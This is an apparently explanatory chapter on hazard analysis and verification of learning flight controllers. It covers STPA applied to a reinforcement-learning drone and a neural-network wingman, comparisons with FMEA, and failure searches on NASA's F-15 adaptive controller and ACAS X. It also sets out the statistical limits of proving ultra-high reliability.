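NASA's F-15 team protected its aircraft against one dangerous output, a hardover, without listing everything that could cause it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies similar reasoning to a whole system. The analyst starts from the states that can lead to harm, looks for commands that would produce them, and only then looks for causes. The analyst can list a danger even if no part has broken, which makes the method attractive for controllers that learn.

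In April 2026 Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues published *RL-STPA*, a version of the STPA hazard analysis method for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They tried it on a simulated delivery drone.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step the controller receives an observation, such as the drone's position and its distance from nearby objects. It issues a command and gets back a number called the reward. The rule that turns observations into commands is the policy, which for the drone is a neural network. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights in search of the policy with the highest expected total reward:

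π* = arg max E[Σ γᵗ · *r*ₜ]

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The drone's developers set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The policy is trained to maximise its average score, so it may risk a rare disaster. Suppose a fast route past a tree earns 10 points on 99 flights out of 100 and ends in a crash, scored at −100, on the other. The fast route averages 8.9 points, so training favours it over a slow route that never crashes but earns only 8. The designers can raise the crash penalty, but only if they anticipate the problem.

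The drone's controller trained for 20 million time steps, and the team then tested the policy as a frozen controller.

### The steps of STPA

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA from an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). The model treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety limits, rather than as a chain of broken components. The *STPA Handbook*, which Leveson and John Thomas published in 2018, sets out four steps:

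1. Name the losses to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. People and organisations can be controllers too.
3. Take each command and ask in what context it would lead to a hazard. The answers are the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. These explanations are the loss scenarios.

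The analyst then turns the results into safety requirements. For the third step, the handbook gives four types of unsafe action, which it illustrates with an aircraft's automatic brake:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | No braking during the landing roll |
| Given wrongly | Braking during a normal take-off, or too little braking on landing |
| Badly timed | Braking starts too late after touchdown |
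| Wrong duration | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

The first entry describes what happened to the Airbus at Warsaw in 1993, when the brakes did not engage until the aircraft's weight had settled. An analyst could have written this entry without assuming that anything was broken. Finding the reason for the delay is harder and belongs to the fourth step, where the analyst would have had to think of that particular landing.

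STPA has no occurrence score, which was one of the cells that nobody could fill in for the adapted gain in a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Under the handbook, analysts assume the worst-case environment and keep an entry even when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work. Without an occurrence score, they also have no ranking of which entries matter most.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) summarises the handbook's two broad groups of loss scenario. Either the controller issues an unsafe command, or the process does not receive a sound command or carry it out properly. Many scenarios in the first group come from a flaw in the controller's process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls. For example, an adaptive cruise control has this flaw if it is still tuned for a full load after the driver has emptied the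 lorry.

### Splitting the drone's mission

A conventional autopilot has separate modules for sensing, planning a path and driving the motors, and an analyst can diagram the commands that pass between them. The drone's network turns observations directly into commands, so a diagram of it would put most of the decisions in one box. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divided the mission by time rather than dividing the controller by module.

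The simulated drone, modelled on a small quadrotor called the Crazyflie 2.0, carries a package through a forest. It may fly at up to 15 metres a second, must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and must deliver within half a metre of the target. The team named three hazards: coming closer to an obstacle than the minimum separation, failing to reach the target, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. From recordings of successful missions, they then identified three subtasks:

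- take-off and flight from point to point
- avoiding obstacles
- descent and landing.

The network still learns the whole mission at once, but the team can test it on one subtask at a time, with a score that measures only that subtask. For obstacle avoidance the score was

penalty = −5 · (*d*ₘᵢₙ − *d*)/*d*ₘᵢₙ

where *d* is the measured distance to the obstacle and *d*ₘᵢₙ is the minimum separation. At 0.10 metres from a tree, with a minimum of 0.25, the penalty is −3.

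The analysis derives its subtasks from successful missions, which may not include the phases of a failure. One of the three hazards is a failure to recover from a violent manoeuvre, but none of the subtasks is a recovery, perhaps because successful flights seldom needed one.

### Four unsafe actions near a tree

The team treated "obstacle avoidance" as a single command and wrote one unsafe action for each type:

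| Type | Unsafe action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not avoid an obstacle it is approaching | Too close to an obstacle |
| Given wrongly | The controller takes avoiding action when there is no obstacle | No recovery from an excessive manoeuvre |
| Badly timed | The controller starts too late to pass safely | Too close to an obstacle |
| Wrong duration | The controller does not avoid the obstacle strongly enough | Too close to an obstacle |

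The network issues a stream of movements and has no separate command for avoidance, which is an observer's label for some of those movements. The team acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that "unsafe agent actions" might be a better name. In practice, it is hard to tell a late turn from a weak one when the only evidence is a curved path that passes too near a tree.

The last row also contains a mistake. The team wrote about the strength of the action in the duration row, but the handbook puts wrong strength under "given wrongly" and reserves duration for an action that stops too soon or goes on too long. As a result, the team left out the case in which the drone turns back towards its target before it has cleared the tree. This seems likely to happen in a cluster of trees.

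### From a hazard to a wind limit

In ordinary STPA, analysts find loss scenarios by reasoning about the control structure. With a neural network there is little to reason about, so Senczyszyn and colleagues ran tests instead. They placed the drone a fixed distance from an obstacle with the target on the other side, flew it 20 times, and repeated this with more wind or more trees. The entry about weak avoidance can be followed from start to finish:

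| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | Damage to the drone |
| Hazard | Less than the minimum separation from an obstacle |
| Constraint | Stay at least 0.25 m away |
| Unsafe action | Avoidance not strong enough |
| Test | 20 runs past one tree in a 9 m/s wind |
| Result | 11 successes |
| Operating limit | Wind of no more than 4.5 m/s |
| Change to training | Practice at each wind level, and a penalty for passing too close |

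Out of 20 runs in each condition, the drone succeeded in all 20 in still air and in a 2.25 m/s wind, 19 at 4.5 m/s, 11 at 9 m/s and 8 at 18 m/s. With three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 18. In the 9 m/s wind, its avoiding action was sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong. The team's analysis had listed the first of these failures but missed the second, which the test found.

The sharp fall in success between 4.5 and 9 m/s is useful to know, and a developer who tested only in still air would have missed it. The operating limit is much less convincing, because the results don't rule out failure rates that few operators would accept in a delivery drone. At 95% confidence, 20 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, and 19 in 20 with a rate of up to about 22%.

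The wind limit also conflicts with the team's own constraint, because the drone came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree even in still air, where every run counted as a success. The team notes this but does not count it as a loss scenario. Under STPA, however, the hazard had already occurred, and analysts assume the worst about what follows. A wind limit cannot fix this fault, since it also occurs without wind. The new penalty in training might fix it, but Senczyszyn and colleagues leave the results of retraining to future work.

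They acknowledge other weaknesses. People have to choose the subtasks by hand, and the tests show which conditions are associated with failure but not why the network fails. The simulator may differ from a real forest. Comprehensive testing needs a lot of computing and may still miss rare cases, so the method cannot guarantee a complete list of scenarios.

Because the analysis takes so much computing, it has to rely on a grid of test conditions, as ordinary simulation does. The team's plan lists eight kinds of disturbance, including sensor noise, slow actuators, fog and moving obstacles. Testing five levels of each would require 390,625 combinations, or about 7.8 million flights at 20 runs per combination, while the published results cover six conditions.

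Retraining adds to the work because it produces a different policy. Extra practice in wind could make the drone worse at something it did well before, so the team's procedure is to return to the subtasks and test again after each change. A controller that kept learning in service would also need retesting as it changed, but nobody would be there to do it.

### A neural network that joins a formation

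In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) used STPA before there was a network to test. They planned a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation behind a piloted leader. A simpler runtime monitor changes any command that would cause a collision or take the aircraft out of the test range, and a safety pilot can take over at any time.

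The diagram has 17 signals inside the wingman aircraft alone. The analysis lists four unsafe actions for the network's output to the monitor: an unsafe command, no command, a command at the wrong time and a failure to record data. It gives only one cause for the unsafe command, training that ignored the safety constraints. It gives nine causes for an unsafe command from the monitor that could lead to a collision or loss of control, including a faulty position report, a wrongly entered separation distance and a speed given in feet per second when the next unit requires knots.

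The analysis is more detailed for the monitor than for the network because engineers write the monitor's rules, and an analyst can examine each one for possible faults. The network's rules do not exist until training ends, and nobody can read them afterwards. The analysts therefore required that the training either include penalties for breaking the constraints or run with the monitor in place. An inspector can check that the developers did this, but that does not show that the network learned to obey the constraints.

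The analysis was more productive for the system around the network than for the network itself. While working through the signals, the team realised that someone might change the boundary of the test range in flight, which might leave the aircraft too close to the new boundary for the monitor to keep it inside. Testing the network alone would not have revealed this hazard. The team decided that the interface should check the new values before passing them on, and that any changes should be made while the safety pilot is flying.

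Hobbs and colleagues describe their tables as work in progress, and because their test is hypothetical, there are no incidents to compare with the tables. Their approach, which produces requirements for the connections before training, could be combined with the drone team's search for weaknesses in the trained policy.

### What the method cost a flight-test team

In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, McCafferty and Bumgardner report how STPA worked for people who had an aircraft to fly, a remotely piloted 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320 with six electric propellers. The aircraft had an autopilot but no learned controller. They examined 33 control actions and found 73 ways those actions could be unsafe.

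One unsafe action on the list was raising the flaps at low speed. An operator would do this only if he overestimated the aircraft's speed, which could happen if the display showed the wrong speed or did not mark the stall speed. The team's remedies included cross-checking the speed and having the operator say each action aloud before taking it. Because the analysis assigned no probabilities, nobody could dismiss an entry by saying that an operator would never do that.

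Drawing the control structure also exposed mistaken beliefs about the aircraft. Team members disagreed with the documentation about whether a roll command moved the flaps. The engineer who had programmed the controller then found that the command was in the code but disabled.

McCafferty and Bumgardner needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials before they felt comfortable with STPA. The analysis took significantly longer than the hazard analysis that flight testers normally do, but they thought it likely to identify more risks. A pilot study at Google, cited in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), also suggests that the effort can be worthwhile. Two engineers spent five months, part-time, on the reliability of a service. Google judged that if the defects they found had been caught at the start, at least four major incidents would likely have been avoided. Google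 made that judgement in hindsight, and its service was not a controller of the kind discussed here.

The flight testers struggled to identify specific hardware or software failure modes. Using STPA, they found the hazard "aircraft performance is limited", for example, but could not determine whether they had chosen the right batteries. They left component failures out of their study because an earlier analysis had covered them. An FMEA would have been the natural way to check the batteries, because it starts from individual components.

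They also removed any unsafe action that depended on several failures or on an earlier unsafe action. This kept the list manageable, and they recommend layered protections against cascading failures if a team analyses the full system. But excluding these actions loses much of what STPA could add. The X-15 accident was a chain of such events, and this rule would have excluded most of its later steps.

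### Does STPA suit learning systems better than FMEA?

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) argue in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that traditional methods work best when hazards come from broken parts and the system does not learn or adapt, whereas an AI system can create a hazard while behaving exactly as its developers trained it to. They study how people lose control over AI systems, and they offer prompts for finding causes in each part of a control loop. Their example is an intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats. The framework does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents or systems that modify their own training, although the argument against traditional methods is strongest for the latter. It also does not try to address alignment, which concerns whether an AI system's goals match human intentions.

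The argument is reasonable, but it is not a comparison of results. Two studies have made such comparisons, though neither used a learning controller.

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to a text-to-image product. They looked at three stages and spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
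| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The totals are equal by coincidence, because a failure mode and an unsafe action are different things and the analysts stopped at lists they call illustrative. The contents of the lists are more informative. Both methods revealed that a filter for foreign words also removes new English ones. STPA added failures between teams, such as one group sending its filtering requirements to another too late. FMEA was especially thorough on the steps of a process. Neither analysis examined the inside of the image model, and Rismani and colleagues found it hard to see how to divide such a model into components or draw it as a control structure.

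The other study, *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), compared the methods on safety-critical software. Participants who used STPA scored on average 12% higher on effectiveness than those who used FMEA, and took 22 minutes longer. The methods did not differ significantly in how easy they were to understand or use. This is modest evidence in favour of STPA for software in general, rather than for reinforcement-learning controllers specifically.

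Ordinary STPA may be too coarse for systems that learn. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces DeepSTPA, a variant that also covers the development process and the finer functions of the learned component. In its comparison, ordinary STPA identified only part of the hazards, while DeepSTPA took more time and was more complex. The comparison favours the paper's own method, and a more detailed diagram will produce more entries.

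On this evidence, teams with a learning controller have good reason to use STPA to find hazards that come from interactions or arise without a fault. There are no measurements that justify dropping FMEA, which remains the better tool for batteries, sensors and actuators.

### Complete types, open scenarios

The handbook calls its four types of unsafe action "provably complete" because a command is either missing when the system needs it or present. If it is present, it can be wrong in itself, start at the wrong time or end at the wrong time.

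Considering all four types for a command guarantees that the analyst has not overlooked a fifth, but the diagram may still omit some commands. The four types also don't identify the contexts in which a failure could occur. For example, "the controller does not avoid an obstacle it is approaching" covers both a tree and a thin wire at dusk, but an analyst could write it without thinking of the wire.

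The loss scenarios are even more open-ended. In the slides *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas asks whether the search for scenarios could become as rigorous as the search for unsafe actions. He proposes starting with a few broad scenarios, looking for a solution to each, and adding detail only if none is found. In later slides, *Developing STPA Scenarios* (2025), he sorts the broad scenarios into four classes according to which parts of the control loop go wrong.

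A reviewer can check that an analysis covers all four classes, but nobody can check that the detail within each class is complete. A broad solution, such as NASA's floating limiter, also works against scenarios that nobody has described.

The adaptive gain, which fitted badly into an FMEA worksheet, is easy to enter in STPA because the entry needs no broken part or failure rate. The unsafe action is "the controller commands more tail movement than the aircraft tolerates at that moment", and the hazard is a growing oscillation. In one scenario, the gain still suits the thin air the aircraft has just left, as in the X-15's final dive. Others would involve noise, quiet periods or a jammed tail, and the list could go on indefinitely.

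The resulting requirement still needs a number. In the handbook's brake example, the entry for late braking gives only "TBD seconds" (to be determined), a figure engineers can settle by calculation and braking tests. The limit on an adaptive gain has no such fixed figure, so STPA leaves the same gap as the FMEA worksheet.

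## Searching for failures of a learning flight controller in simulation

An analyst who cannot predict which gains are dangerous can test the controller in a simulator, where crashes are harmless and a computer can run thousands of flights overnight. The hard parts are choosing which flights to simulate, because there are too many combinations of conditions to test them all, and deciding what to conclude if none of the flights fails.

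At NASA's Ames Research Center, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet searched for failures in a 2001 computer model of the F-15's learning controller (*Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, 2010). Engineers had used the model to study neural networks, and it predated the simplified networks that flew in 2006. Nobody had planted errors in it. The team had no requirements document and did not know what errors, if any, the model contained.

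### 487 simulated flights

The team varied 11 parameters: eight gains in the conventional part of the controller and three that set how fast the networks learned. With five values for each, a full grid would take 5¹¹ runs, or about 49 million. The team instead chose runs so that every combination of values for any three parameters appeared at least once. There are 165 ways to pick three parameters from 11 and 125 combinations of values for each, which makes 20,625 combinations. Each run covers 165 of them, so 487 runs were enough. This design should catch most failures that depend on three parameters or fewer, unless the dangerous range is much narrower than the spacing of the values. Whether it catches a failure that depends on four parameters is a matter of luck.

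Each run lasted 10 simulated seconds, during which the pilot's controls moved one way and then the other in pitch, roll and yaw simultaneously. The software flagged a run if the aircraft rotated too fast (more than 200 degrees a second in roll, for example), if its height or angles jumped implausibly between steps, or if any output became infinite or "not a number" (NaN). NaN is the result of an undefined calculation, such as infinity divided by infinity.

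Slightly over half the runs produced a NaN. This is a serious fault in a flight controller because any arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, so it spreads around the control loop. A comparison such as "is the command greater than the limit?" is also false for a NaN, so a limiter that relies on that test alone would let it through.

### From a symptom to a line of code

To find the cause, the team first used TAR3, a machine-learning program that looks for parameter ranges in which failures are more common. It found one parameter that mattered by itself, a conventional roll gain with a nominal value of 0.5. When this gain was between 0.54 and 0.60, fewer than one run in ten succeeded. At lower values, close to half the runs still failed, so capping the gain at 0.54 would not have solved the problem.

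The team also tried a model checker, a program that explores the states another program can reach and reports how that program reached a bad one. The checker has to hold each state in memory, and it ran out during its first pass around the control loop, while the networks were still computing their weights. When the team removed the networks, the checker completed several passes, and the same 487 simulated flights produced no NaNs.

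These results pointed to the network that corrected the roll command. The team recorded all of this network's inputs and outputs during a simulation and found a moment when ordinary inputs produced a NaN. They gave the model checker those inputs and the code of the roll network alone, which was small enough for it to handle. The checker's trace led to an exponential function whose input nobody had checked for size. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, the exponential of anything above about 709 overflows to infinity. Limiting the input got rid of the NaNs.

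Dividing the system this way made up for the weaknesses of both tools. The simulations could cover the whole controller but not show why it failed, and the model checker could find the cause only in a small piece of code with known inputs. Thompson and colleagues don't report how many hours or how much money the work took. The 487 runs add up to 81 minutes of simulated flight, so computing time was probably a small part of the total. Choosing which piece to isolate took the most ingenuity, and the team could do this because the designers had drawn the controller as separate blocks.

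The bug could be listed in an FMEA worksheet as "input to exponential too large". It may also have been a symptom of another problem, because a value in the hundreds suggests that some quantity in the loop was already growing. The team did not try to determine whether the flaw was in the design or the code. The NaNs could also have hidden violations of the rotation limits, and the team does not report whether the repaired controller stayed within them.

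### Random sampling

Thompson and colleagues chose their runs to cover combinations, so "slightly over half" is not an estimate of how often the controller would fail in service. Engineers estimate that rate with Monte Carlo simulation, drawing conditions at random with the frequencies they expect in operation and counting the failures. If the true probability of failure is *p*, the typical relative error of the estimate after *N* runs is about 1/√(*Np*).

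Designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems have used this method on a very large scale. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work behind ACAS X, the international standard that replaces the older TCAS. Both systems track nearby aircraft and tell the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate if a collision looks likely. TCAS uses hand-written rules, while ACAS X uses a table of numbers that a computer optimised beforehand and that does not change in flight.

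Engineers need realistic close encounters to test such a system, so they built a statistical model from nine months of radar tracks over the United States. The model generates starting positions for two aircraft and then moves them forward step by step. The engineers count a near mid-air collision when the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces figures from a set of about 75 million simulated encounters, in which the probability of a near mid-air collision was 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS. At the ACAS X rate, 75 million encounters contain about 27,000 near mid-air collisions, so the sampling error is below 1%. An event with a probability of one in a billion would most likely not occur in that many encounters. Katz and colleagues write that a reliable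 estimate of such a probability would need billions of encounters, and by the formula above, limiting the error to 10% would take 100 billion.

### Following the slope

A gradient search uses each run to choose the next. NASA's Langley Research Center built a tool of this kind called RASCLE (Robustness Analysis for Control Law Evaluation), which Jacklin describes. It connects to an existing nonlinear simulation and moves through the uncertain parameters in the direction in which stability falls fastest, so as to reach an unstable region in as few runs as possible. In outline, each step is

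θ_new = θ − η · ∇*M*(θ)

where θ is the list of parameters, *M* measures how stable the controller is and η is the size of the step. A simple way to estimate the slope ∇*M* is to change each parameter slightly in turn. With 11 parameters this takes 12 runs a step, so 20 steps take 240 runs.

A local search that only moves downhill stops at a nearby minimum, which may not be the lowest. Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite (2005) instead used global optimisation, which also samples far from the best point found so far. They searched for the worst pilot commands and aircraft model errors at the same time.

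A gradient search also needs a measure that gets worse gradually as the failure approaches. The NaNs in the F-15 model provided little gradient to follow because, outside one narrow range, they were evenly mixed with successes. In the first of Rohrs's simulations, the stability margin with the gains frozen at their current values showed no advance sign of the failure, although it is the obvious measure for a controller that learns.

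### An opponent that looks for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing treats the surroundings as an opponent. A reinforcement-learning agent controls the disturbances, such as gusts or the movements of other aircraft, and earns a reward for making the system fail. Lee and colleagues point out that failure by itself is too easy a goal. A simulated driver can always swerve into the car under test at the last moment, but designers learn little from a collision that nobody could have avoided. The agent therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

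maximise ∏ₜ *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), subject to *s*_end ∈ *E*

Here *x*ₜ is the disturbance at step *t*, *s*ₜ is the state of the simulation, *p* is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of that disturbance in that state, and *E* is the set of failures. Suppose one path to a failure needs three gusts with a probability of 0.1 each, and another needs one gust with a probability of 0.0001 and two with a probability of 0.9 each. The products are 0.001 and 0.000081, so the path with three moderate gusts is the better result because it is more likely.

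The agent's reward has three parts:

- a fixed bonus if the simulation ends in failure
- minus the miss distance if it ends without one, so that a near miss scores better than a wide one
- at every other step, log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ).

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the bonus is large enough, an agent that maximises its total reward will therefore look first for any failure, and then for the most likely one.

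The US Federal Aviation Administration gave the team prototypes of ACAS X as compiled software whose internal state they could not see or set. They got around this by letting the agent choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. A given sequence of seeds always produces the same encounter, so the agent could return to any situation by replaying the seeds that had led to it. It chose between seeds with a method called Monte Carlo tree search, which at each branching point picks the seed with the highest value of

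*Q* + *c* · √(log *N* / *n*)

*Q* is the average reward after choosing that seed, *n* is the number of times the agent has tried it, *N* is the number of times the agent has been at that point, and *c* sets how much the agent explores. The second term is large for seeds the agent has rarely tried, which stops the agent from settling too early on a promising path.

| Search | Starting positions | Result |
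|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | Near mid-air collisions from 18 |
| Three aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | Near mid-air collisions from 25 |
| ACAS X fails where TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28 failing paths, from 10 starts |
| TCAS fails where ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39 failing paths, from 22 starts |

On the same laptop and with the same computing time, plain Monte Carlo simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found no near mid-air collisions.

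In one encounter, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before he responded, so he began his climb from below the other aircraft. The system reversed its advice too late. The comparison with TCAS showed that ACAS X's longer wait before alerting spares pilots many unnecessary alerts but can be dangerous when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast.

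The most useful finding was an encounter between three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, sending one up and the other down. An aircraft that gets contradictory messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In this encounter, all three aircraft got contradictory messages, so all three received the same vertical instruction and converged. Every message followed the rules, and no component had failed. The developers already knew about the problem. The encounter's probability density was nearly six billion times that of the other three-aircraft example that Lee and colleagues describe, which is a good reason to deal with it first.

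The 18 in 100 is not a risk of collision, because the starting positions came from a model of aircraft already on conflicting paths and the agent then searched for disturbances that would make them collide. The probability densities also don't convert directly into a rate per flight hour. The agent could use only the disturbances the simulator allowed, and in the simulator the sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed advisories after a fixed delay. The search therefore could not have produced an accident like the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which the pilots of one aircraft followed the air traffic controller's instructions instead of their conflicting TCAS advisory.

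### What finding nothing proves

The search found no near mid-air collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft starts. Lee and colleagues say it is uncertain whether one was unreachable in these cases or the agent failed to find it.

Random testing does better here, because a clean record puts a limit on the failure rate. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of no failure in *N* hours is then e^(−λ*N*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

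e^(−λ*N*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / *N* ≈ 3/*N*

| Failure rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying non-stop | 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Jacklin notes that certifiers often want failure rates below one in a billion. Confirming a rate that low would take a very large number of trials, and the same problem limits what road testing can show about driverless cars.

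Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the argument for aircraft and reactor software in general. They used a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, ten times stricter than the last row of the table. At that rate, a single copy of the software would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing once. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

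They then considered whether the record of bugs found and fixed could shorten the wait. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the remaining bugs cause failures less often as the program improves, and waiting for the 23rd bug to appear would take 340,000 years.

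In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) accept that software might be good enough to meet ultrahigh dependability targets, but in most cases they doubt that anyone can show it. They observe that makers of the most critical software do not usually supply a rigorous demonstration. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In slides from June 2025, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) was still asking what regulators should make of expensive analyses that "are so often wrong".

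A thousand computers, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. However, the resulting bound would apply only to failures in the simulation. If the simulator leaves out a small lag, as the designers' model did in Rohrs's example, more simulated hours will not reveal its effects.

### Three replies

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. If the simulator draws conditions *x* from a distribution *q* instead of the true distribution *p*, the estimate is

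(1/*N*) · Σ *F*(*x*ᵢ) · *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

where *F* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose that only a severe gust can cause a crash, that such a gust occurs on one flight in a million, and that it causes a crash half the time. Plain sampling would need about two million flights to see one crash. An engineer who simulates only flights with severe gusts will see around 500 crashes in 1,000 runs. Each one counts for a millionth, which gives the right answer of one crash in two million flights.

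The engineer had to know that gusts were the problem. If a frozen sensor also causes crashes but *q* never produces a frozen sensor, the estimate omits those crashes and gives no sign that they are missing. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a suitable *q* can be difficult. The cross-entropy method helps by adjusting *q* over several rounds. In a typical version, each round keeps the runs that came closest to failure and shifts the sampling towards similar conditions. This improves the search near failures it has already approached, so it may still miss an isolated failure elsewhere.

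*Prior evidence* can also shorten testing. For example, engineers might be 99% sure, from reviews and experience with similar systems, that a controller fails no more than once in a billion hours, and see a 1% chance that it has a bug that causes a failure every 10,000 hours. The expected failure rate is then about 1,000 per billion hours. After 50,000 hours (less than six years) without a failure, the bug is very unlikely, and the expected rate falls to about 8 per billion. But if the possible bug causes a failure only once in a million hours, the same test lowers the expected rate only from 11 to 10.5 per billion. The final figure then depends almost entirely on the engineers' initial 99%, so they need a good reason for it.

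Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a figure on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception. A program that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet their target. This exception does not apply to a flight controller, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

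*Proof* covers every case at once instead of sampling. The ACAS X table takes up a lot of memory, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in compressed form. These networks became one of the first test cases for neural-network verification. Katz and colleagues give an example of a property that a verifier can check: if both aircraft are in level flight and the other aircraft is below, the network always advises upwards.

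One common technique tracks ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron outputs 2*a* − *b*, or zero if that is negative. If *a* lies between 1 and 2 and *b* between 0 and 1, the output lies between 1 and 4 for every such input. The ranges become too wide as they pass through further layers, because the method ignores how the neurons' outputs depend on each other. If a later neuron subtracts this output from itself, the true answer is 0, but the calculated range is −3 to 3. Verifiers address this by splitting the inputs into smaller ranges and checking each piece. Halving the ranges of five inputs once gives 32 pieces, and halving them again gives 1,024.

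A proof like this covers only the network's response to its inputs, not the radar that supplies them or the pilot who acts on the advice. Methods that cover the whole loop exist, but Lee and colleagues note that they scale poorly, so users often simplify the system first. Katz and colleagues still said in October 2025 that certifying systems with neural networks will require new regulatory processes. The version of ACAS X that regulators accepted uses the table.

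### When the system changes between tests

The 3/*N* bound assumes that λ is the same in every hour of testing and service. A controller that learns in service breaks this assumption, because its gains in the thousandth hour differ from those in the first.

In Rohrs's example with a sensor offset of 0.3, an instability takes about 22 hours to develop, so two-hour tests that each start with reset gains would miss it. A million such tests would give an upper bound of 1.5 failures per million hours. Even if every test was sound and the bound was calculated correctly, a plant that runs without a reset would fail at about 30,000 times that rate.

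Butler and Finelli note in a footnote that if the chance of failure per input changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission, starting each test with the system in a state it could have reached by then. They conclude that if estimating a constant rate is intractable, we should not expect estimating a changing one to be tractable. They were considering a system that changes with elapsed time, whereas an adaptive controller changes with everything that has happened to it, so a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with different histories does not provide 1,000 copies of one system.

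Resetting the gains before every flight would fix the statistical problem, because each flight would be a new trial of the same system, including its learning. *N* would then count flights instead of hours. The controller would lose what it had learned about its own aircraft, but that may matter little if its purpose is to cope with damage within a single flight.

Without resets, each change to the controller in principle calls for new tests, and the F-15's learning rule updated its weights 80 times a second. The ACAS X developers spent 15 months alternating between adjusting and evaluating their system, and Katz and colleagues list having to repeat the simulations after every update as a drawback of this approach.

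A simulation can include the controller's learning. Adaptive stress testing can in principle handle a changing gain, because it needs no access to the controller's internal state and the agent can replay a whole history from its seeds. The length of the history is a bigger problem. The ACAS X searches ran for at most 50 steps of one second each, whereas 22 hours of drift would take 79,200 steps. While a gain drifts, the output can look normal until shortly before the loop goes unstable, so a reward based on miss distance would give the agent almost no guidance for most of that time.

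A verifier can allow for learning by treating the weights as extra inputs that can take any value within their limits. For the F-15's 23 weights, halving each range just once gives 8.4 million pieces. Even then, the result would hold only while the weights stay fixed.

Tiwari (2010), in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, analysed the adaptation itself in a model-reference adaptive controller, the same general type as Rohrs's. He wrote templates for the assumptions and guarantees, with blanks for the numbers, and used an algebra program to decide whether some choice of numbers makes the guarantee hold in every case the assumptions allow. This kind of proof concerns the controller's equations, and Thompson and colleagues observe that most verification work has likewise dealt with theoretical models and seldom with the code that runs. Such a proof would not have revealed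 the NaNs in the F-15 model, because an exponential never overflows in an equation.

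## Driverless taxis and traffic situations missing from the safety analysis

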